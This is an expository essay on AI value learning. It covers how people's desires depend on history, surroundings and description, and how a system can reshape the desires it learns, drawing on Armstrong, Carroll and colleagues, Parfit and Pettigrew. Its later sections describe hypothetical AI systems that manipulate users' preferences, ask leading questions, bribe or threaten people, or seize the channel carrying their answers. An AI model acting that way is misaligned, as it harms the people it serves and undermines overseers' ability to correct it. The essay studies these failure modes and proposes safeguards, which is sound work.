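where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value they get from some further outcome x. Suppose that Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Without the vaccine her expected value is −10, and with it −4. Being vaccinated is worth 6 to her even if r is zero. If she learned that she was immune anyway, it would be worth nothing.

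This could help a great deal with Ana. Given that she wants to finish her novel, a system can infer that she would want a backup of the manuscript, even if she has never made one. It could also infer that losing her draft would upset her, before that ever happens. The paper supports the idea with examples and with neuroscience research that explains human motivation in terms of expected value, but does not test it in a working system.

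The proposal supplements inference from behaviour. If a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies or may have mistaken the can for tuna. De Font-Reaulx would settle this with prior knowledge that Ben hates anchovies, which the system must already have learned somehow. The method also reproduces values that rest on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, the formula will correctly show that they value it, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should help them smoke.

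This kind of reasoning works best for things that people want as a means to something else. A system could use it to predict that Ana would like a quieter flat, because she writes better in silence. If she values writing for its own sake, the system could not use this reasoning to predict her wish to write. In the formula, that wish is part of r(o), which the system would have to learn from what she does and says.

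## How desires depend on circumstances

Suppose a system has correctly learned that Ana wants to write for its own sake. It has learned this about Ana as she is now, living in her current flat. Her desire is contingent on her circumstances in several ways, which raise different problems for a designer.

Ana's desire goes back to a chance remark by her teacher. A system that only has to help her this month can ignore that history, but it matters when a designer asks what she would want after hearing new arguments, or when Ana asks herself whether to trust a wish that began by accident.

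What she wants also depends on her present surroundings. She wants to scroll when her phone is in her hand, but she might not think of it all week in a cabin without reception. A system can measure this by observing her in different places, but the measurements don't show which place brings out her real desires.

Finally, an observer can describe Ana in more or less detail, even if nothing about her or her flat changes. "Ana wants to be a novelist", "Ana wants approval" and "Ana repeats whatever once earned her praise" may all predict that she spends the same evenings writing. A system that accepted the first description might look for a publisher, while one that accepted the second might simply compliment her.

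### Thermostats, crisps and heroin

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argues that no description of what a person wants is the true one. He starts with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one setting and one switch for the furnace. We can say that it wants the house to be at the set temperature. But if someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat does nothing to clear them, and it now behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm.

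Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these the thermostat really wants. An observer can look for a description that holds in more environments, but each improvement makes the description more mechanical. Eventually the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. At that point, the observer might as well describe the thermostat in terms of physics instead of desires.

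Steiner describes himself in the same way. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When he is offered Doritos, a brand of crisps, he eats those instead, so the observer has to change the description to "he wants things that taste good". If he were given heroin, he would act like someone who wants more heroin, and the observer would need anatomy and chemistry to predict that. Steiner denies that the crisps reveal a true desire that fruit had satisfied less well, and holds that the first description stopped working when the environment changed.

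Armstrong and Mindermann show that observation and simplicity cannot identify what a person wants. Steiner goes further and doubts that there is a unique answer to identify. He still accepts that people have ordinary, contingent wants, the kind they mention when they describe themselves and one another. A system would therefore have to learn how people describe people. Steiner grants that these descriptions may also fail once a powerful system starts searching through situations that nobody had in mind.

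Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objected that anyone who builds an AI already wants something from it. People who discuss which AI to build rely on some notion of wanting, and if they wanted nothing they would have no reason to build one or to refrain. She also argued that it is hard to make predictions without this notion. Most people can't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves, but they can predict that he will beat a random opponent because they know he wants to win and plays well. An observer who treated him as a complicated thermostat would have to work out his moves to predict the win.

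Steiner replied that he was denying only a special, essential kind of wanting. When he says it would be bad for an AI to assume that kind exists, he means bad relative to what he ordinarily wants, according to his current model of himself. He thought an AI could not locate that model and treat it as the true one, because he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible. Taylor answered that Steiner's brain must still combine them somehow when he acts. If it uses a simple rule, an algorithm could replace the rule. If it does something subtle, working out what it does may be the most urgent task in value learning.

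Taylor's chess example shows that it is often most useful to describe people in terms of what they want, and Steiner's examples show that any such description applies only in a limited range of circumstances. An assistant that arranges Ana's week probably stays within that range. Steiner's argument is a much more serious problem for ambitious value learning, which needs a function that is safe to maximise in conditions unlike any that people have known.

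### Different lives, different values

Another participant in the exchange between Wei Dai and Shah thought it trivially true that different past experiences would have given him different values, for example if he had read Eliezer Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. He saw no problem in this, because a system can take him as he is now, as Shah had suggested. The harder question is whether a person's future values are already settled. Shah took Dai to mean that they are not, since someone who hears convincing moral argument A but not B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears B but not A.

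The participant hoped that his goals would stay close to what he already cares about most, whatever order he heard the arguments in, so long as nobody was trying to steer him. He granted that other people may have no such stable core. Neither side had evidence about how common such a core is.

A system that optimises one utility function handles unsettled values badly. Suppose that an evening of writing will be worth 3 to Ana and an evening with her partner 1 if she comes across argument A, and the reverse if she comes across argument B. The system gives A a 51% chance and, as in Shah's account of uncertainty, maximises the average. Writing scores 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 1 = 2.02 and time with her partner scores 1.98, so the system fills all five evenings with writing. If the chance of A were 49%, it would schedule no writing. Her whole week depends on which argument she is slightly more likely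 to come across, and in almost half of cases she would end up with the schedule she likes least.

Shah added that if Dai was right, the problem would extend beyond ambitious value learning to any framework in which an AI optimises an expected utility. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if experience changes values in regular ways, a system could learn which values people have and how experience tends to change them. Shah replied that a distribution of values does not provide a true utility function, by which he meant a single function whose perfect maximisation leads to the best outcome.

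His conclusion is convincing for a system that fixes a function and maximises it without limit, but it seems too strong for one that plans Ana's week from a rough estimate of her values and asks her again next month. Her values then need to be stable for only a few weeks, although the system's actions in that time may change them.

### How people acquire values

How much a person's values could have differed depends on how people get them. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed, traces values to past rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile:

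1. The smile activates the person's reward centre.
2. The brain assigns credit to the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke.
3. It strengthens those thoughts and generalises them.
4. This leaves behind a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

Several shards can be active at once, each favouring some plans and opposing others. If the theory is right, a teacher's praise may have left Ana with a shard that becomes active when she sees her notebook but not when she picks up her phone. Her history and her surroundings would then affect her desires through the same mechanism. This mechanism does not ensure that the shards are consistent with one another.

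Pope and Turner also argued that genes cannot install most values directly. A learned concept such as death has no predictable location in the brain, so genes have no fixed place to attach a fear of it. One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. A defender of the theory replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution is unlikely to have built it in, and that genes may adjust how the brain learns instead of installing values directly.

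The reader also noticed a resemblance to research on the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of its brain make competing bids to flee, mate or track prey, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest. This supports the idea of competing bids, but lamprey behavior is weak evidence about human desires such as wanting to write a novel. A less friendly critic thought that most of shard theory's true claims had been made before and that most of its new ones were confused.

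*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) begins with animal evolution. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls its sense of taste a vicarious selector, an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Evolution added many more, including pain, fear and attachment. People also learn selectors, such as beliefs and social norms, and can avoid a thorn bush by imagining stepping into it.

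Vicarious selectors explain why Steiner eats the crisps. A taste for rich food is a good guide where rich food is scarce, but it works the same way in a supermarket, where rich food is plentiful. Vicarious selectors may also limit how contingent desires are. Almost everyone dislikes being cold, hungry or in pain, whatever they were taught, so a system could predict Ana's desire for a warm flat much more confidently than her desire to write a novel.

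Heylighen adds that these mechanisms work on different problems and over different timescales, and that evolution never combined them into a single utility function. People could still have one in the sense that matters for value learning, since their preferences could be consistent even if no part of the brain calculates utilities. But if evolution added the mechanisms piece by piece, designers have little reason to expect consistency.

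### Norms that become desires

People also take on desires from those around them. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to separate these from a person's own values. He takes a person's values to be whatever they yearn for when they imagine it, such as a great night of dancing. He uses "Goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value, such as not stealing, following rules and not picking one's nose. When a society condemns a gay man's attraction to men, the attraction usually remains and he also feels ashamed. Wentworth thinks people should follow their values, but he warns that those who simply throw out Goodness may end up broke, in prison or excluded by people who had trusted them.

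Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, objected that this overlooks norms that people have made their own. His example is a 12-year-old girl who loves wearing a crop top with giant sweatpants, a style she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, and she has a cosy way of arranging her pillows that she has never mentioned to anyone. Wentworth's division accounts for the pillows and the lecture on kindness, but it does not easily account for the clothes, because her enthusiasm for them is real even though it came from other people.

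Wentworth accepted that culture can install real values. For example, a style that a girl's culture promotes is part of her values if imagining it makes her yearn for it, but not if she mostly feels social anxiety or a yearning to be liked. This is a large concession, because the test now depends only on what she feels today. If a society has succeeded in shaping someone's feelings, the society's values count as that person's own.

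Dai raised the case of communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth compared this to heroin. People usually have good reason to avoid having their values overwritten, but once it has happened, their new values give them no particular reason to undo it. Another commenter thought that heroin exposed a gap in the account. An addict and a gay man may both yearn for something that society condemns, and both may wish they did not. The commenter held that the addict is right about what he wants to want and that the gay man is mistaken, a difference that yearning cannot reveal. (Dai made a related objection with the case of a sadist.)

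Byrnes has also argued that other people's approval affects which desires we regard as our own. Someone may feel like both reading in bed and going for a walk. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors, he will probably say he wanted to walk but is addicted to his book. If they admire readers, he will probably say he wanted to read but was too restless.

The same could be true of Ana, who says she wants to write and calls scrolling a lapse. If her friends made their living online, she might not call it that. Asking people to approve a utility function therefore does not make it independent of their circumstances, because their standards for approving it depend on those circumstances too.

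### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as if they had discovered what they value. They say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and found it disappointing. Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They propose that the brain keeps beliefs about its own values and treats feelings of reward as evidence about those values.

In one example, a person eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae, and she feels disgusted. Someone else tells her that they are healthy, which raises her opinion of them because she already values health, but gives her no new pleasure. Later she reflects that she has an inborn aversion to putting insects in her mouth, and decides that her disgust is weak evidence about whether she values escamoles.

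The last step follows the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that escamoles conflict with her values and, independently, a 50% chance that she has the aversion. Either one would cause disgust, and nothing else would. Once she feels disgusted, the probability of a conflict with her values rises to 0.5/0.75 ≈ 67%. If she then learns that she has the aversion, that probability falls back to 50%, because the aversion fully explains her disgust.

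Byrnes doubted that there is any fact about people's values for their beliefs to converge on, though saying that people learn about their values suggests one. He thinks that desires only shift as people learn and think. In *Valence & Normativity* he argues that desires, preferences and values are all built out of valence, roughly the brain's signal of how appealing a thought is. Another commenter compared this change in desires to wine maturing in a barrel, which becomes something new rather than revealing what it always was.

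Wentworth and Lorell replied that they claimed only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about. A follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to an unfamiliar object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only in the video, but a viewer can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. Values could similarly be a stable pattern in what a person finds rewarding.

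The comparison explains how people can be mistaken about their values, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Suppose someone who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. She could say that the illness is distorting her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is well. One commenter pointed out that both descriptions fit everything she has felt and that no further evidence could decide between them. Wentworth agreed that two people with similar rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions. So, as Dai had suspected, more reflection would not necessarily lead Ana to one answer.

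### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they cannot have. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox's desires change without his choosing or noticing it, which makes him less frustrated. He never tasted the grapes, so he has learned nothing about them, and he would probably want them again if someone lowered the branch.

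Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who had been deprived for years. Sen discussed a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were especially deprived. Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had not considered their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them that they were. Both concluded that satisfied desires are a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, and proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be.

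A value learning system could easily make such deprivation worse. In general, a system that gives people what they want will do the least for people who have learned not to want much. Suppose ten publishers reject Ana's novel and she stops wanting to publish it. Her behaviour and statements now agree, so the system has no evidence of a mistake. It stops telling her about publishers, which makes her less likely to ever want to publish again.

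But it would be wrong to dismiss every desire that has adapted to circumstances. Most adults have given up wanting to be astronauts and are no worse off for it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned against using the idea of adapted desires to explain away what disabled people say about their own lives. If the only reason to doubt a disabled person who says she is content is the belief that nobody could be content in her position, then dismissing her contentment as adaptation is circular.

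A desire that may be adaptive is therefore worth checking. The assistant could tell Ana about a small press looking for first novels and see whether her interest returns. This is like lowering the branch, and it leaves the decision to her. The test is much less practical when the missing option is clean water or a fair wage, because an assistant usually cannot provide either.

### Does a contingent origin discredit a desire?

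Ana may feel that she has less reason to act on a wish that came from a chance remark. In philosophy, a debunking argument uses the origin of an attitude against it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but the pill would have produced it either way, so you no longer have any justification for it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped human values regardless of which values are correct.

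The pill is a problem because beliefs are supposed to match the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether desires have anything to match. Subjectivism is the view that what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, depends on that person's own attitudes. If it is true, a different teacher might have made something else good for Ana, but writing is no less good for her now. Dale and Saad compare moral views of this type to etiquette. Different attitudes would have led to different table manners, but nobody thinks this shows that ours are mistaken. If some lives are better than others regardless of what people want, Ana has more reason to worry, since a chance remark is unlikely to have pointed her towards the best one.

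Even subjectivists must give some weight to where attitudes come from. Suppose what is right depends on what people would accept if they reflected on their attitudes with full information. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief on learning certain facts about how the belief evolved. On this view, evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief by that person's own standards.

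The same can happen to a desire. Imagine the teacher told Ana she had a rare talent, and she now learns he said this to every pupil. She has lost her reason to think she is talented. She may well stop wanting to write if she writes only because she believes she is, but if she has come to love the work itself, the remark explains how she started and the discovery gives her no reason to stop. A system with a record of the remark would still need information about what her desire depends on today. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to record which values depend on which others would be useful because it separates what Ana values for its own sake from what she values because of a belief.

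Contingency alone cannot discredit a desire. Every desire, including the desire to have only well-founded desires, has causes, and almost any desire would have been different if its causes had been different enough. An argument based only on contingency would therefore count against all desires equally, and would give Ana no reason to favour one way of spending her evenings over another. According to Dale and Saad, arguments against all values at once are arguably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to overhaul most of what one believes. Arguments against particular values, such as the desire for retribution, have to show that something was wrong with the specific process that produced those values.

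An AI system could get this distinction wrong. Dale and Saad describe one that learns in training to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts. After its release, it might also reject the importance of friends and family, which may come from the same instincts. Ana's assistant would then discount her evenings with her partner. Designers could try to keep such arguments away from the system, but a capable one would probably come across them or work them out for itself.

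A safer approach is to let people judge the origins of their own desires. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) notes that a person's moral views would also have been different if they had developed differently. People can respond by moving towards the views of others, or they can keep the views they happen to have. Some will want to abandon any value with a dubious source, and a system that follows their preferences would have to take origins into account. Others will keep their values, just as a football fan can keep supporting his team while fully accepting that he would have supported a different one if he had grown up in another town.

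## When the system changes the desires it is learning

Ana's teacher, phone and friends have all shaped what she wants, and an assistant that arranged her evenings for months would too. Unlike her teacher, the assistant would have a score to maximise. If the score measures her satisfaction, the assistant can raise it by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want things that are easier to supply.

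A system can change the desires it is learning without anyone intending it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

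### Why a learner steers what it learns

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the problem to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent that is still learning its values already has provisional ones, and it uses them to judge its options, including whether to ask a question. If it understands people well enough to predict their answers, it could question whoever is likely to give a convenient reply, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and supply the answers itself.

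Armstrong's example is an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right. Suppose it judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, each worth half a point, and score 1.5. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that the answer will be "cake" and it will bake one, scoring 0.5, and a 50% chance that the answer will be "death" and it will cause three, scoring 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask.

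A designer can fix this by having the agent judge each possible future by the values that would be correct in that future. Asking then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But the problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. If it already expects to hear "cake", asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still scores 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, it would try very hard to get the same answer.

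Armstrong's solution borrows a rule from probability theory. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident of a claim should already be more confident today, so new evidence leaves a rational person's confidence unchanged on average. Armstrong requires the same of values:

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h),

where C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, a is any action and h is any fact. In words, nothing the agent does may change, on average, the probability it gives to any utility function.

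The condition has to hold given every fact h because some statements mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, but does not yet know which. If it learns nothing about whether cakes or deaths are right, it will make three of whichever is easier, for an expected score of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder one is right, it will make only one and score 1. On average, this information makes neither cakes nor deaths more likely to be right, yet the agent expects a higher score if it doesn't hear it.

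Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and so proposed a cruder one that is indifferent to having its values changed. When it switches from utility function u to utility function v, its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

The two added terms are the score the system expects on v if it switches and the score it expects on u if it carries on. Suppose Ana's assistant is maximising her writing and expects to score 10. She may tell it to maximise time with her partner instead, and it expects to score 4 on that target. If it switches, it can expect 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the instruction. It also gains nothing by talking her into a target on which it could score 50, because 50 − 50 + 10 is also 10.

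Indifference has drawbacks, some of which Armstrong acknowledges. The agent plans as if no switch will ever come, so it would give up any number of Ana's future dinners with her partner for slightly more writing today. It has no reason to protect the equipment she uses to give it new instructions, and it might build other agents that lack the switching rule.

The remedy also applies only when the agent's own target changes. If the target is "whatever satisfies Ana at the time", it stays the same however much Ana changes, so the compensating terms never take effect and the assistant can still gain by changing her.

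### A reward function that responds to the system

Carroll and colleagues model this case directly. Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which combines an environment of states and actions with one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ along with everything else:

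T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. A system influences someone, on this definition, if their reward functions develop differently from how they would have developed had it done nothing.

A designer could treat θ as part of the state, which would make the problem look ordinary again, but they would still have to decide which of the person's reward functions to use when scoring each event.

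Suppose an evening of writing is now worth 10 to Ana and an evening of scrolling is worth 4. If the assistant nudged her towards her phone for 12 weeks, writing would then be worth 3 to her and scrolling 12. For simplicity, assume she would write on all five free evenings a week if the assistant left her alone, and scroll on all five if it nudged her. A year has 260 of these evenings, and the nudging takes up the first 60.

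| Who scores the year | Without nudging | With nudging | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is now | 260 × 10 = 2,600 | 260 × 4 = 1,040 | Leave her alone |
| Ana as nudging would make her | 260 × 3 = 780 | 260 × 12 = 3,120 | Nudge |
| Ana as she is on each evening | 260 × 10 = 2,600 | 60 × 4 + 200 × 12 = 2,640 | Nudge, by a little |

The table assumes that the assistant knows exactly what each Ana wants. Better inference would therefore not settle the disagreement.

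The third verdict depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Nudging lowers the score by 6 points an evening for 60 evenings, or 360 in all, and then raises it by 2 points an evening. It therefore comes out ahead only if the assistant plans more than 240 evenings ahead. Over six months, nudging would score 1,080, compared with 1,300 for leaving her alone.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. The system in their result maximizes the person's total reward, measuring the reward at each moment by the reward function the person has then. If it plans far enough ahead, it will cause the change whenever the person's average reward afterward would be higher than the best average they could have without the change.

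Making a system plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. It rules out slow forms of influence and reduces the incentive to use others, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harms. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though people come to distrust its recommendations. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

The third row of the table also adds points from two different versions of Ana, which is another weakness. A utility function has no natural zero or unit, so we can't tell from her preferences alone that the later 12 is more than the present 10. If we instead score each version's worse activity 0 and her better activity 1, the year totals 260 without nudging and 200 with it. Nudging then never gives a higher total, however far ahead the assistant plans. A company that trains a system on clicks or star ratings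 has in effect chosen a common scale for its users' earlier and later selves, probably without noticing.

### Eight objectives for a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system. The third column shows how each applies to Ana, assuming she would not change if left alone.

| Objective | How it scores the year | Result for Ana | Main weakness |
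|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening by Ana as she is then | Nudge | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every evening by Ana as she is at the end | Nudge (3,120 against 2,600) | Ignores what she thought before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | Every evening by Ana as she is at the start | Leave her alone | Can lock in desires she would have outgrown |
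| Natural shifts reward | By Ana as she would have become without the system | Leave her alone | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how she develops | Leave her alone | Also rules out teaching, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the current evening, by Ana as she is then | Leave her alone | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
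| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the function | The designer has to choose the function |
| ParetoUD | Accepts a plan only if every possible Ana ranks it at least as high as inaction | Leave her alone | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can have a reason to change a person's desires even when it scores by the initial ones. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he would come to dislike the life if he took it up. A system that scores by his initial desires will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points in every period by the standard of his later desires. The same case is a counterexample to natural shifts reward, and also to privileged reward if the privileged function is Derek's original one.

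Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, a Pareto-efficient policy that is unambiguously desirable. It allows influence that every possible self would welcome. Lessons that made Ana a better writer might pass, if the Ana who prefers scrolling didn't object. Nudging fails because it scores 1,040 against 2,600 by her present standards. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. If the selves disagree too much, only inaction passes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

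Developers already approximate several of these objectives without having chosen them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

Learning a user's reward function once and then training a chatbot to maximise it is close to optimising initial reward. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man called Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, since by then he may express the preferences that the chatbot has entrenched.

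The evidence that deployed systems do this is suggestive. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattering chatbots as documented cases of undesirable influence, and both fit the model. But someone can click on a headline or enjoy a compliment and still want exactly what they wanted before. The other examples are deliberately simple, and prove that each objective can fail without measuring how much real systems change what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related feedback loop, in which a system's recommendations contaminate the data that developers later use to train it, making users more alike and serving them less well.

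### Choosing among a person's successive selves

Philosophers have long asked which of a person's selves should count. The case of Derek is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit recalls that from age 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He then lost it, though he thought no less of poetry. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

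Parfit uses this case to argue against the view that a rational person should try to fulfil the desires they have at any point in their life. Someone who holds this view must either accept that he had a strong reason to write poems, or say that past desires do not count. But if desires can stop counting because they are past, it is hard to explain why future desires, which the person does not have now either, should count as much as present ones. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument for ignoring desires that people no longer care about.

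The dispute matters for Ana because her wish to write would become a past desire once the nudging worked. If past desires don't count, the assistant would then have no reason to undo what it had done.

Parfit also distinguishes desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that do not. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Someone who has worked for fifty years to save Venice may want the city to survive even if they stop caring about it. Ana's desire to write could be of either kind. If she wants to write only while she enjoys it, losing the desire leaves nothing unfulfilled. If she wants to finish her novel whatever she later feels, losing the desire before the novel is done leaves that desire unfulfilled. An evening of writing could be worth 10 to her either way, so a system that learned only the number would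 not capture the difference.

Parfit separately considers desires that rest on value judgements. He discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks the young man must give priority to his present values, because he cannot give equal weight to what he believes worthwhile and what he believes worthless. If the young man expects to grow wiser, and believes that a particular change he can already predict will be an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind.

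Parfit takes seriously the worry that the young man is arrogant to trust his present values so much. But he points out that the worry applies equally to the young man's confidence in his own values over other people's. It therefore does not support a rule that balances only one person's past, present and future values.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues for balancing the values a person holds at different times. He spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He proposes treating a person as a corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. Decisions use the present self's beliefs, and the utility of each outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that the different selves assign to it.

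Suppose Ana's present self has weight w and her self at the end of the year has weight 1 − w. Without nudging, both selves score the year at 2,600. With nudging, the average is

1,040w + 3,120(1 − w),

which exceeds 2,600 only if w is below 1/4. Nudging is therefore right only if her later self counts more than three times as much as her present one.

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely two selves are connected. Another self can count for more if the present self benefits from sacrifices it made, if the two share memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, or if they share values. The Ana who loves scrolling shares few of the present Ana's values, which counts against nudging. But a gradual change might preserve more of the other connections than a sudden one, so the method could favour slow manipulation, which Ana is also least likely to notice. The average also requires a common scale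 for the utilities of different selves, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem.

A simpler rule, choosing whatever the person will later be glad of, is unreliable, as Pettigrew's case of Cheragh shows. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she will regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the book would disappoint her and she would wish she had not bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had written it.

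Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. Any child she conceived now would be very likely to develop an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she did not wait. That gladness is a poor reason to conceive now, because the choice would produce it. Alice's satisfaction with her diet is poor evidence for the same reason.

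In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know in advance how much some experiences, such as becoming a parent, will be worth to them. These experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about most. Paul concludes that people cannot choose whether to have such an experience by calculating its expected utility, but can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

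Pettigrew replies that an unknown utility is one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose 40% of people like Ana who became parents value parenthood at 2 and 60% at 4. She can give it an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports is not authentic, because Ana has not imagined the life for herself. An AI system with records of many lives could supply much better statistics than Ana's friends. She would then rely on its forecast of who she would become, which she could not check by imagination, and the system might have a stake in her answer.

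### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

People usually also care how a change came about. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. A system that maximises real-time reward will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Most readers would object to this, but many would approve if the same numbers described exercise, which Bob hates until he gets used to it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective.

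Data about a person's choices can have the same limitation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and might ignore illegitimate ones. Designers can give people's later judgements more weight if those are better formed, or use methods that are robust to noise if the changes are random. To choose, they need to know what caused the change. If a record shows Ana writing less each month, the cause could be a considered decision, a bad winter or the assistant itself.

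*Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that a system that shapes what people want can satisfy their expressed preferences as well as one that respects their agency. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to define alignment as regulating AI systems' influence on how human preferences develop. This definition addresses the right problem, but regulators would still need to know which influence to allow.

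One possible test is whether the person asked for the change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less, and who expects that spending time with his more frivolous friend Gail would help. Ana might similarly ask her assistant to help her lose her taste for scrolling. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions score situations and actions but not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest letting reward functions score those changes too.

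Requiring consent in advance is too strict a test for education, since people often cannot appreciate a subject until they have studied it. It can also be too lenient, because an earlier nudge may have produced the consent. Asking for consent afterwards has Deborah's problem.

Another test concerns the method of influence. The assistant may give Ana honest reasons but may not wear her down or exploit her when she is tired. This fits many people's sense of what is wrong with manipulation. But to apply the test, a system needs to know which of Ana's responses are reasoning and which are weaknesses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it cannot learn this from her behaviour alone. Philosophy offers less help than one might expect because, as Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, philosophers have discussed at length how changing preferences affect rational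 choice but have hardly considered how they affect autonomy.

It may be impossible to compare Ana's desires with those she would have developed without the assistant if she has used one since childhood. Doing nothing is also not always neutral. An assistant that says nothing while a social media company competes for her evenings lets that company shape her desires.

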